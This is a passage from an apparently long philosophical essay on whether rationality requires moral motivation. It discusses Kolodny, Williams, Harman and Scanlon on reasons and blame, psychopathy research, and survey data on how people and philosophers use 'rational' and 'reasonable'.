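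If Finlay is right, Jo isn't irrational, and subjectivists lose their standard example of irrationality. They can still hold that reasons depend on desires, and Finlay thinks they can do so more consistently because they no longer have to explain a norm that doesn't depend on desires. He says he would reverse the argument that the instrumental norm requires further norms, and conclude that because there are no further norms, there is no instrumental norm.

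### Whether we have reason to be coherent

Niko Kolodny grants that coherence is a genuine standard of rationality, but in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) he asks whether we have any reason to meet it. Coherent people usually get more of what they want, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to be coherent on an occasion when coherence would do no good.

Suppose a woman believes that she has decisive reason to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go. She is being irrational. If every requirement of rationality gave people a reason to comply, they could create reasons just by believing they had them. The woman would have a reason to intend to go even if her belief were absurd and she was perfectly well.

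A common reply is that she has a reason only to avoid the combination, so she could instead stop believing that she ought to go. Jo's case seemed to work like this. Kolodny thinks the doctor case is different, because the woman can't sensibly reason from "I don't intend to go" to "so I must have no reason to go". To resolve the conflict by reasoning from the attitudes she has, she has to form the intention to go.

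Suppose a woman believes she has decisive reason to see a doctor but doesn't go. On Kolodny's account, she feels pressure to go because she believes she has decisive reason to. When we call her irrational, we are pointing out that she isn't doing what she herself thinks she has reason to do. She may have no reason to be coherent as such, and if she is perfectly well, she may have no reason to see a doctor.

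Kolodny's argument makes the charge of incoherence less serious, but it doesn't favour subjectivism. Someone can accept it and still think that other people's agony gives the torturer a decisive reason to stop. The argument also counts against the idea that an incoherent agent always has a reason to become coherent. If the malicious nurse means to poison a patient but keeps forgetting to order the poison, we don't have to say that he has a reason to be better organised.

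### What the subjectivist can keep

A subjectivist may reject moral authority because she thinks no norm could bind agents who don't care about it. If so, she must say the same about coherence. She can still follow Hubin and treat coherence as a standard without any further authority. She can then call Jo irrational but not the torturer, because only Jo's attitudes conflict. But she has no grounds for thinking that coherence has a kind of authority over Jo that morality lacks over the torturer, since either of them may not care about the standard they violate.

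She can also follow Dreier and claim real authority for the instrumental norm alone. This keeps the contrast between Jo and the torturer, but it means accepting a norm that binds agents whatever they want. She can then no longer reject moral norms just because they are supposed to bind agents in the same way. She has to say that nobody has shown moral norms to be indispensable to having reasons. This is reasonable, since Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments failed, but a better argument could prove her wrong, whereas Mackie hoped to rule out such arguments in advance.

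If she gives up the authority of both, as Finlay does, she can still say that the torturer isn't acting against reason. But she must say the same about Jo, Howard and everyone else, so it hardly counts in his favour.

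## Condemning an agent without calling it irrational

A subjectivist who won't call the torturer irrational can't tell him that he is failing to see a reason to stop, or expect a good enough argument to change his mind. But most people who condemn cruelty aren't complaining about bad reasoning, so she may still be able to say much of what they say.

### The husband who doesn't care

Bernard Williams discusses a more ordinary case in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, which appeared in a 1995 collection of his papers. A man treats his wife badly. We tell him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, and he replies that he doesn't care. Suppose he means it, and that thinking clearly about what he does care about wouldn't lead him to treat her better.

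Williams thinks we can still call this man selfish, sexist or brutal. He denies only that the man is failing to see a reason to be nicer. In the questions and answers at the end of *Internal and external reasons*, Williams considers someone whose motives are all selfish and says that this person's trouble "is not characteristically irrationality".

"Brutal" is also a more useful word than "irrational." If your sister were thinking of marrying this man, you would want her to know that he was brutal. Calling him irrational would tell her less, because the word also applies to a man who keeps buying gym memberships and never goes to the gym, and she could be very happy with a man like that.

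When we call the husband brutal, we criticise him for being unmoved by his wife's misery. An objectivist might argue that this criticism makes sense only if her misery gives him a reason to change, but we can explain it by what we care about. We don't want people to be miserable, so we dislike and fear men who don't mind making them miserable. The husband needn't share our concern for the description to fit him.

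### Blame and the wish for respect

Blame is harder for Williams to explain. When we blame the husband, we seem to be telling him that he had a reason to act differently. Ng (2022) describes the resulting conflict in *Blame Without Reasons*. If people's reasons depend on their motives, and we can blame them only for ignoring their reasons, then we can't blame the husband, though most of us would.

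Williams answers that most of us want to be respected by people we respect, and that blame often works through this wish, by treating a person as if he already had a reason and so helping to give him one. Williams calls this mechanism proleptic, from a word for representing something as already the case. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, compares it to a parent who lends a teenage son the car and tells him, "I trust you." The parent doesn't fully trust him yet, but hearing this may help to make him trustworthy.

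Suppose a colleague walks into your office without knocking, and you blame him for it. If he values other people's privacy and was just careless, your blame reminds him of something he already cares about. If he values privacy only a little, your annoyance may get him to give it more weight. In Tsai's proleptic case, he doesn't care about privacy at all, but he does want you to think well of him. Your blame shows him what you expect, and he realises that he will lose your respect if he keeps barging in. He now has a reason to knock, but on Williams's view it is strictly false that he had one when he opened the door. Advice can give people new reasons without this awkwardness, because it concerns what they will do next.

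Pamela Hieronymi objects that a wish for respect is the wrong kind of motive, and *Properly Proleptic Blame* (Bagley 2017) develops her objection. A student might wear the school colours on game day because he would be ashamed to disappoint the quarterback, without thinking the quarterback has a point. If the husband is polite to his wife only because his friends would otherwise despise him, he is responding to his friends and not to her. Tsai accepts that this is second best, and compares the husband to a child who shares toys to avoid a time-out and only later comes to see why sharing is fair.

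Tsai also worries about the pressure this kind of blame puts on people. Telling you that I won't respect you if we go for fast food is manipulative. Blame that relies on someone's wish for respect carries a similar but less explicit threat. The less a person shares our values, the more we have to rely on this wish, and the closer our blame comes to manipulation or coercion.

The method doesn't work at all on someone who cares about nobody's opinion. The husband may not be so extreme. If he ignores his wife's opinion but dreads his brother's, then his brother can give him a reason to behave better by blaming him. But if he doesn't want anyone's respect, blame gives him no new reason. Tsai considers such a person to be beyond blame's reach. (Whether psychopaths are real examples is a separate question.)

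### Harman on Hitler

Gilbert Harman thinks that some moral judgments, and not just blame, assume that the agent shares our motives. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he uses "inner judgments" for claims that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He argues that these judgments imply that the agent had reasons to comply and that the speaker endorses those reasons. He also thinks such reasons depend on the agent's motives, so a speaker who makes an inner judgment has to assume that the agent has the relevant motives. We can call someone evil or a savage without assuming this.

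One of Harman's examples is a contented killer who grew up in a criminal organisation. He is loyal to its other members and despises everyone else. His bosses send him to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the killer ought not to do it, because that would imply our objections to murder carry some weight with him. We can still say that he is a criminal and that the police should hunt him down.

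Harman's relativism is the view that agents can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, meaning demands that no further moral demand explains. He means more than that different people ought to do different things. Harman (1978) points out that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but they may both be following the principle that one should drive on the side required by law and custom.

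He therefore solves Brink's puzzle as a relativist, by denying that the prohibition on torture applies to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) contrasts him with the early Foot, who would have said that the "ought" still applies to the killer but that he need not have a reason to obey it.

His best-known example is Hitler. Harman finds it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews, or that it was wrong of him to do so. This sounds too weak, and we would rather say that Hitler was evil. Harman accepts that what Hitler did was wrong and should never have happened, because those judgments are about the act and the event. He thinks the inner judgment is odd because a man who could give such an order was beyond the reach of moral considerations. He doesn't think the size of the crime explains the oddity, since he doesn't find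 it odd to say that it was wrong of Stalin to order his purges. In Stalin's case, we can imagine that he had moral scruples but decided that his cause mattered more.

The example is weak evidence for Harman's view. "It was monstrously wrong of Hitler to order the murder of the Jews" sounds natural, yet it is also an inner judgment. The sentence without "monstrously" probably sounds odd because it is an understatement, and many people would find the corresponding sentence about Stalin just as feeble. Harman's view also makes the propriety of the judgment depend on private facts about Hitler, but nobody needs to know whether he felt pangs of conscience before saying that it was wrong of him.

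Hitler is also a poor example of an agent with no relevant false beliefs. He believed many falsehoods about Jews, so even Hume could have called his hatred unreasonable. Harman's contented killer is a better test, and people disagree about him. Some will say without hesitation that he ought not to kill the bank manager, and if they use "ought" as Foot did, they aren't implying that he has a reason not to.

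### Whether blame is unfair

Russ Shafer-Landau, a moral realist, argues that our practices of blame and punishment don't fit the view that reasons depend on motives. It seems unfair to blame people for not doing something they had no reason to do. If the husband has a reason to be kind only if he cares about something that kindness would serve, then he has a better excuse the less he cares, and a perfect one if he is completely heartless. *Why Should I Care?* (Verjee 2021), an article in an undergraduate journal, defends the view that reasons depend on motives against Shafer-Landau.

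But heartlessness isn't much like an ordinary excuse. If a friend misses your birthday party because the invitation never arrived, you stop blaming him, since his absence no longer suggests that he doesn't care about you. The husband's explanation, by contrast, confirms the indifference his wife was complaining about.

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon says that to blame someone is to judge that his action shows something about his attitudes that impairs his relations with other people, and to change one's own attitude to him in response. In Scanlon's example, you learn that some acquaintances were making cruel jokes about you at a party, and that your close friend Joe laughed along and added embarrassing details you had told him in confidence. You may stop confiding in Joe, or stop thinking of him as a friend, without having to show that an argument could have persuaded him to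 defend you.

Scanlon answers the charge of unfairness by distinguishing blame from penalties. Before we fine or imprison people, we should give them a fair chance to avoid the penalty. But nobody has an unconditional claim to another person's trust or friendship, so you don't have to give Joe a fair chance to keep yours. Scanlon thinks we still owe some things to people we blame, such as rescuing the husband if he is drowning.

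Scanlon would add that the husband has a reason to be kinder. A subjectivist can reject that claim but keep most of Scanlon's account of blame. The wife has her own reason to leave, because she wants to live with someone who minds whether she is unhappy, and her husband doesn't mind. Her response also differs from avoiding a dangerous dog, because her husband understands that she is unhappy and has decided that it doesn't matter, and a dog makes no such judgment.

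Scanlon's critics object that his account of blame leaves out anger. Bagley finds both kinds of blame in a scene from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret asks her husband, Henry, to let her sister spend one night in his first wife's old cottage. Henry refuses because the sister has had a lover, although he once had a mistress himself. Margaret seizes his hands and insists that he see the connection. He accuses her of blackmail. She lets go, and when she next sees him, she returns his keys and says she is leaving.

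Scanlon's account fits Margaret's decision to leave. It doesn't fit her anger so well, because while she is angry she wants Henry to recognise that he has been unfair, and she would have no use for an apology made just to keep the peace. Once she concludes that he won't recognise it, she is no longer angry, but she doesn't think any better of him.

Bagley argues that this kind of angry blame makes sense only if the offender could come to see the point by thinking soundly from what he already cares about. But if Henry would see the point by thinking soundly, it is puzzling why Margaret should be hostile instead of just explaining it. Bagley answers that Henry's values may not determine what he would conclude. He could reason his way to sympathy for the sister or to a defence of respectability without making a mistake. Margaret's anger is an attempt to lead him to sympathy, and she is ready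 to oppose him if he defends respectability instead.

Bagley thinks we shouldn't keep demanding recognition from an offender who cannot come to sympathize with his victim. She would keep wanting something he will never provide, and that would give him a kind of power over her. She would do better to reject him or hold him in contempt.

Shafer-Landau's objection therefore has some force against angry blame that demands recognition, but little against the withdrawal of trust. Miranda Fricker argues in *What's the Point of Blame* (2017) that blame is too varied for a single analysis to be very illuminating. If she is right, we shouldn't expect a single answer to whether blame requires the offender to have had a reason to act differently.

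### Five responses to the malicious nurse

Suppose a ward manager discovers that the malicious nurse has been withholding a patient's heart medicine so that she will die. He knows what the medicine does, and he doesn't care what anyone thinks of him. The manager can do five things, and only some of them require a claim about his reasons:

1. evaluate his goal;
2. evaluate him;
3. blame him;
4. reason with him;
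5. stop him.

The manager can say that the nurse's goal is terrible. The patient wants to live, and her death would be a disaster for her and her family. Realists, expressivists and error theorists disagree about whether the manager can also truly call the goal morally wrong, but she can condemn it without claiming that the nurse has a reason to give it up.

She can also say that he is cruel. To know this, she has to know his motives for withholding the medicine, because a nurse who misread the chart might have done the same thing through carelessness. She doesn't have to show that he had a reason to have different motives.

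If she blames him by withdrawing her trust and goodwill, she needs only the same facts. If she tells him that he had a reason to give the patient her medicine and ignored it, a subjectivist will say that he had no such reason. If she angrily demands that he recognise what he has done, she assumes that he can. In this case he can't, so her anger makes more sense directed at the rest of the staff.

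He might answer that she is in no position to criticise him. In *Why Blame?*, John Gardner distinguishes doubts about whether someone is blameworthy from doubts about who is fit to blame them. If the manager had been helping him hide the medicine, she might have no standing to blame him, but he would still be cruel.

Reasoning with him does require a claim about his reasons, because the manager has to appeal to something he cares about. Telling him the patient has three children won't help, and he might be pleased to hear it. Telling him he will go to prison may work if he values his freedom, since he would then have a reason to hand over the medicine. An objectivist may be right that the patient's life gives him a reason too, but she can't persuade him with a reason he will never recognise.

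She can stop him without persuading him of anything. She takes his keys, gives the patient her medicine and calls the police. She needs a reason of her own to do this, and saving the patient is an excellent one. She also needs to predict what he will do next, which depends on what he wants and how clever he is. Similarly, hospitals isolate people with dangerous infections without claiming that those people have done anything wrong or irrational.

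Punishing the nurse is more complicated. A court can imprison him only to protect other patients without claiming anything about his reasons. But if it imprisons him because he deserves it, the charge of unfairness applies again, and Scanlon's point about friendship doesn't answer it, because prison is a penalty. A subjectivist can reply that the nurse knew the law and wanted to stay free, so he had a reason to obey and a fair chance to avoid prison. This reply covers most criminals, but not an agent that wants its victims dead and doesn't mind spending the rest of its life in prison.

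## Evidence from psychopathy and from ordinary judgments of rationality

The malicious nurse is imaginary, and we have only supposed that he reasons well. Psychologists have studied real people who seem to care very little about anyone else, and can test how well those people reason. They have also asked members of the public what they mean by "rational".

This evidence can correct some of philosophers' assumptions. A moral rationalist might expect callous people to reason badly in other ways too, and tests could show whether they do. Others might think that ordinary speakers call people irrational for choosing bad means but never for having bad ends, and a survey could check this.

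Evidence about psychopathy or about how people use the word "irrational" can't settle what rationality requires. Even if every callous person were also hopeless at planning, one brain abnormality might cause both problems, as measles causes both a rash and a cough, and callousness might still not be an error of reasoning. If callous people planned as well as anyone else, a rationalist could answer that they ignore the strongest reasons they have. And if everyone stopped calling it irrational to neglect a pension, people would still have reason to save.

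### Hitting people and talking in class

Researchers usually measure psychopathy with a checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. Raters score a person on traits such as superficial charm, lack of empathy and impulsiveness. In North America, a score of 30 or more out of 40 traditionally counts as psychopathy.

Psychopaths look like real amoralists, since they can say which acts are wrong and then do them without remorse. This is a problem for internalists about moral motivation, who think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Internalists can reply that psychopaths don't make moral judgments and only repeat what others call wrong. To assess this reply, we need to know whether psychopaths understand what is special about moral rules.

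The best-known test comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, he asked children about acts such as hitting someone and talking in class without raising a hand. He asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with no rule against it. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine.

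In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all of normal intelligence and charged with murder or manslaughter. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, the psychopaths were psychiatric patients legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths treated both kinds of rule the same way.

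*Psychopaths and blame* points out that the psychopaths tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. This is the opposite of the mistake we might expect, which is to regard hitting someone as no worse than talking in class. Perhaps they lacked the empathy to see why hitting is different. Or perhaps they wanted to impress the researcher, since people in custody have an obvious motive to sound strict about rules.

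Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people who weren't in prison. Participants had to choose between the two categories, so they could no longer easily look good by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict performance, though scores on some components of psychopathy helped to explain it. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

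An offender could do well on this test without sharing anyone's moral views, just as Joyce's visitor to Polynesia could learn to sort acts into tapu and not tapu without believing in the pollution. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study designed to separate people's own moral views from their knowledge of society's. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. The answers suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

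It is also unclear what Turiel's test measures. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing between moral and conventional offences when the two seemed equally serious. Blair's psychopaths might therefore have differed from other people in how serious they thought the offences were, rather than in whether they grasped the distinction.

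Later reviews have found little support for the idea that psychopaths don't know right from wrong. In 2013, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used Turiel's test and five other methods. They tentatively concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgments are subtle, and much smaller than their behaviour would lead us to expect. A later meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only a weak relationship between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. Studies using dilemmas about killing one person to save several have given conflicting results, perhaps because, as *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports, different components of psychopathy are associated with opposite answers.

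Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers have seen a "puzzling dissociation" in psychopathy between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour. This is puzzling if we expect people who know an act is wrong to avoid it. Railton wouldn't be puzzled, since he thinks Hume's sensible knave can understand justice perfectly well.

### Whether psychopaths reason badly

In "How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism" (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols used the case of psychopaths to argue against two versions of moral rationalism. The conceptual version holds that, by definition, a moral requirement is one that rational people are motivated to comply with. The psychological version holds that people can make moral judgments because they can reason.

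Nichols argued against the conceptual version by asking students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most of them thought that he did understand that it was wrong. This counts against the claim that understanding morality guarantees being moved by it. But Michael Smith, one of Nichols's targets, claims only that someone who judges an act to be wrong will either be motivated to avoid it or be practically irrational. Smith could agree with the students and add that the criminal is irrational. To test Smith's claim, Nichols would have had to ask the students whether they thought so too.

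Nichols used Blair's results to argue against the psychological version. Psychopaths failed Turiel's test although their reasoning seemed intact. Autistic children, who often find it hard to take another person's perspective, passed it. Nichols concluded that psychopaths lack a normal emotional response to other people's suffering, and that this response, not reason, explains why the rest of us treat hitting differently from talking in class.

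If Aharoni and his co-authors are right, this second argument loses its main evidence, because there may be no failure for a lack of emotion to explain. But the same result makes psychopaths more convincing as amoralists, since an internalist can no longer say so easily that they don't understand what they are talking about. So Nichols can't use psychopaths both as people who fail to grasp morality and as people who grasp it perfectly well and ignore it. (Victor Kumar suggests a middle position, on which psychopaths have a partial grasp of moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments".)

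Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom replied that psychopaths' ability to reason isn't intact. A person can do well on an intelligence test and still be bad at practical reasoning. In "Moral Unreason" (2005), Maibom argued that psychopaths often fail to take the means to their own ends and don't notice when their ends conflict. In "Do Psychopaths Really Threaten Moral Rationalism?" (2006), Kennett argued that they are largely indifferent to reasons of any kind, including those that concern their own future. They abandon plans on a whim and ruin their own lives as well as other people's. She contrasted them with autistic people, who may struggle to read others' feelings but often care a great deal about doing what they have reason to do.

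A card game that Joseph Newman and his colleagues used in the 1980s supports part of this reply. Players could stop at any time and keep what they had won, but the odds got steadily worse. Psychopathic offenders played longer than other offenders and lost more money. When players had to pause after each card and look at a record of their results, the psychopaths stopped sooner. One explanation is that psychopaths have trouble adjusting their behaviour once they are set on doing something. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, call this one of the most influential models of the condition, but say that its causes are still contested.

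The checklist makes this evidence harder to interpret. It gives points for impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals, as well as for callousness. Some people therefore score high partly because they plan poorly, so we should expect studies of high scorers to find poor planning. Most studies also recruit offenders in custody, and so may miss callous people who planned well enough to stay out of prison.

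A better test would compare people who are equally impulsive and equally intelligent but differ in how callous they are. If the more callous people were also worse at taking the means to their own ends, that would favour Kennett and Maibom. It would favour them even more if training that helped people follow their plans also made them care more about others. The evidence would favour Nichols if researchers found many people who felt no guilt or empathy but saved money, kept appointments and pursued the same career for thirty years.

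Even the results that Kennett and Maibom hope for would show a rather different fault from the one that moral rationalists complain of. A man who gambles away money he wants to keep is irrational by the standards of Hume's followers, as Jo is when she won't pick up the cleaver. Curing him of this might make him richer but no less criminal. And if callous people usually have this fault, the malicious nurse is an exception, since he does what his plan requires, such as ordering the poison on time, but rationalists say that he is irrational too.

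### Rational people and reasonable people

In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) investigated whether people distinguish being rational from being reasonable. In the first study, 239 online participants wrote down the first three characteristics that came to mind for people who behave rationally and for people who behave reasonably. Participants thought of both as intelligent and calm, but they more often associated rational people with logic and suppressing emotion, and reasonable people with honesty, kindness and fairness. They also thought society sees reasonable people as less selfish than rational ones.

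The researchers found a similar contrast in more than five billion words of online news. Of the 100 nouns that most often followed "rational", 33 concerned abstract or individual matters and 4 concerned circumstances or other people. For "reasonable", the figures were 6 and 40.

They then asked about choices in economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player has $10 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. Participants expected a reasonable person to share between 7% and 20% more than a rational person, depending on the experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Gauthier's parcels illustrated, 387 participants predicted what each sort of person would do:

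| | Would cooperate | Would defect |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | 190 (49%) | 197 (51%) |
| Reasonable person | 303 (78%) | 84 (22%) |

So people connect "reasonable" with consideration for others. They connect "rational" with self-interest less strongly, since about half the participants thought a rational person would cooperate even though defecting has a higher payoff.

The words also had a small effect on what people did. In a preregistered experiment, 1,116 people recalled a time when they had acted either rationally or reasonably, and then played the Dictator Game. Those who recalled a reasonable action offered $4.28 on average, and those who recalled a rational one offered $3.96. Nearly two thirds of the "rational" group still gave away at least half.

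Most participants in these experiments were North American, so the researchers repeated two of the studies in Pakistan. Street merchants and rural people who lived mostly by barter also expected reasonable people to share more. Among bank employees, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Participants' judgments of what was reasonable depended on how the partner had behaved. If you had cooperated in the first round and your partner had cheated you, they thought it both more rational and more reasonable to defect in the second round than to cooperate again. If you had cheated a cooperative partner, they thought it reasonable to cooperate next time and unreasonable to cheat again, though either choice could be equally rational. Their reasonable person behaves a lot like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who cooperates with cooperators and not with cheats.

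When the researchers asked about negotiations and legal disputes, participants tended to want a rational person to act for them and a reasonable person to act for the other side.

This gives subjectivists some support, since they can say that ordinary speakers already criticise selfish people without calling them irrational. But "unreasonable" is too weak a word for Gibbard's Caligula. It is much better suited to inconsiderate people, such as a neighbour who plays the drums at midnight.

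The games also can't show whether people think a goal can be irrational. Grossmann and colleagues describe the folk idea of rationality as maximising one's preferences, but they measure it mainly by how much money a player keeps. An agent that cares only about curing strangers of malaria would maximise its utility by giving the $10 to a stranger who needed treatment. Participants who expect a rational person to keep the money may think rationality is selfish, or may just assume the player wants the money.

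To find out, researchers could state clearly what Caligula, Jo and the man who ignores future Tuesdays each want and know, then ask people whether each is irrational. If most people said yes about Jo and no about Caligula, they would be using the word roughly as Hume's followers do. If most said yes about Caligula, the researchers would need to check that these people weren't just expressing horror, perhaps by also asking about Rawls's grass-counter.

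More recent work suggests that selfishness is only part of what people mean by "rational". In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) studied 2,130 English speakers in Western countries and 697 Mandarin speakers in China. Participants regarded both rational and reasonable judgment as careful and deliberate, but they preferred rational people for jobs with well-defined problems and clear rules, and reasonable people for jobs that call for interpretation. Even when participants sorted objects with no social significance, the word "rational" made them more likely to follow a single rule, and "reasonable" made them more likely to go by overall similarity. If "rational" suggests following rules and calculating, people may see a methodical torturer as very rational.

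### What philosophers say

Philosophers use these words more carefully, but they don't agree either. In 2020, PhilPapers, which runs an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each view. Respondents could choose more than one answer or give a different one, so the figures don't add up to 100%.

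| Question | Answers | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% | 1,719 |
| Which view of practical reason is right? | Aristotelian 38.7%, Humean 30.6%, Kantian 18.9% | 888 |
| Do moral judgments motivate by themselves? | Internalism 41.0%, externalism 39.3% | 1,429 |

Moral realism is therefore about twice as popular as the Humean view of practical reason. We can't infer that realists reject the Humean view, since Railton accepts moral realism and still thinks reasons depend on desires. We also can't assume that everyone who chose "Aristotelian" or "Kantian" thinks the malicious nurse is irrational. Wedgwood calls his own view neo-Aristotelian, and on that view the nurse is irrational only if his beliefs or his evidence favour his patients' recovery.

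The survey question on practical reason didn't define its three labels. More than a fifth of the philosophers offered the question skipped it or said they didn't know enough about the subject to answer.
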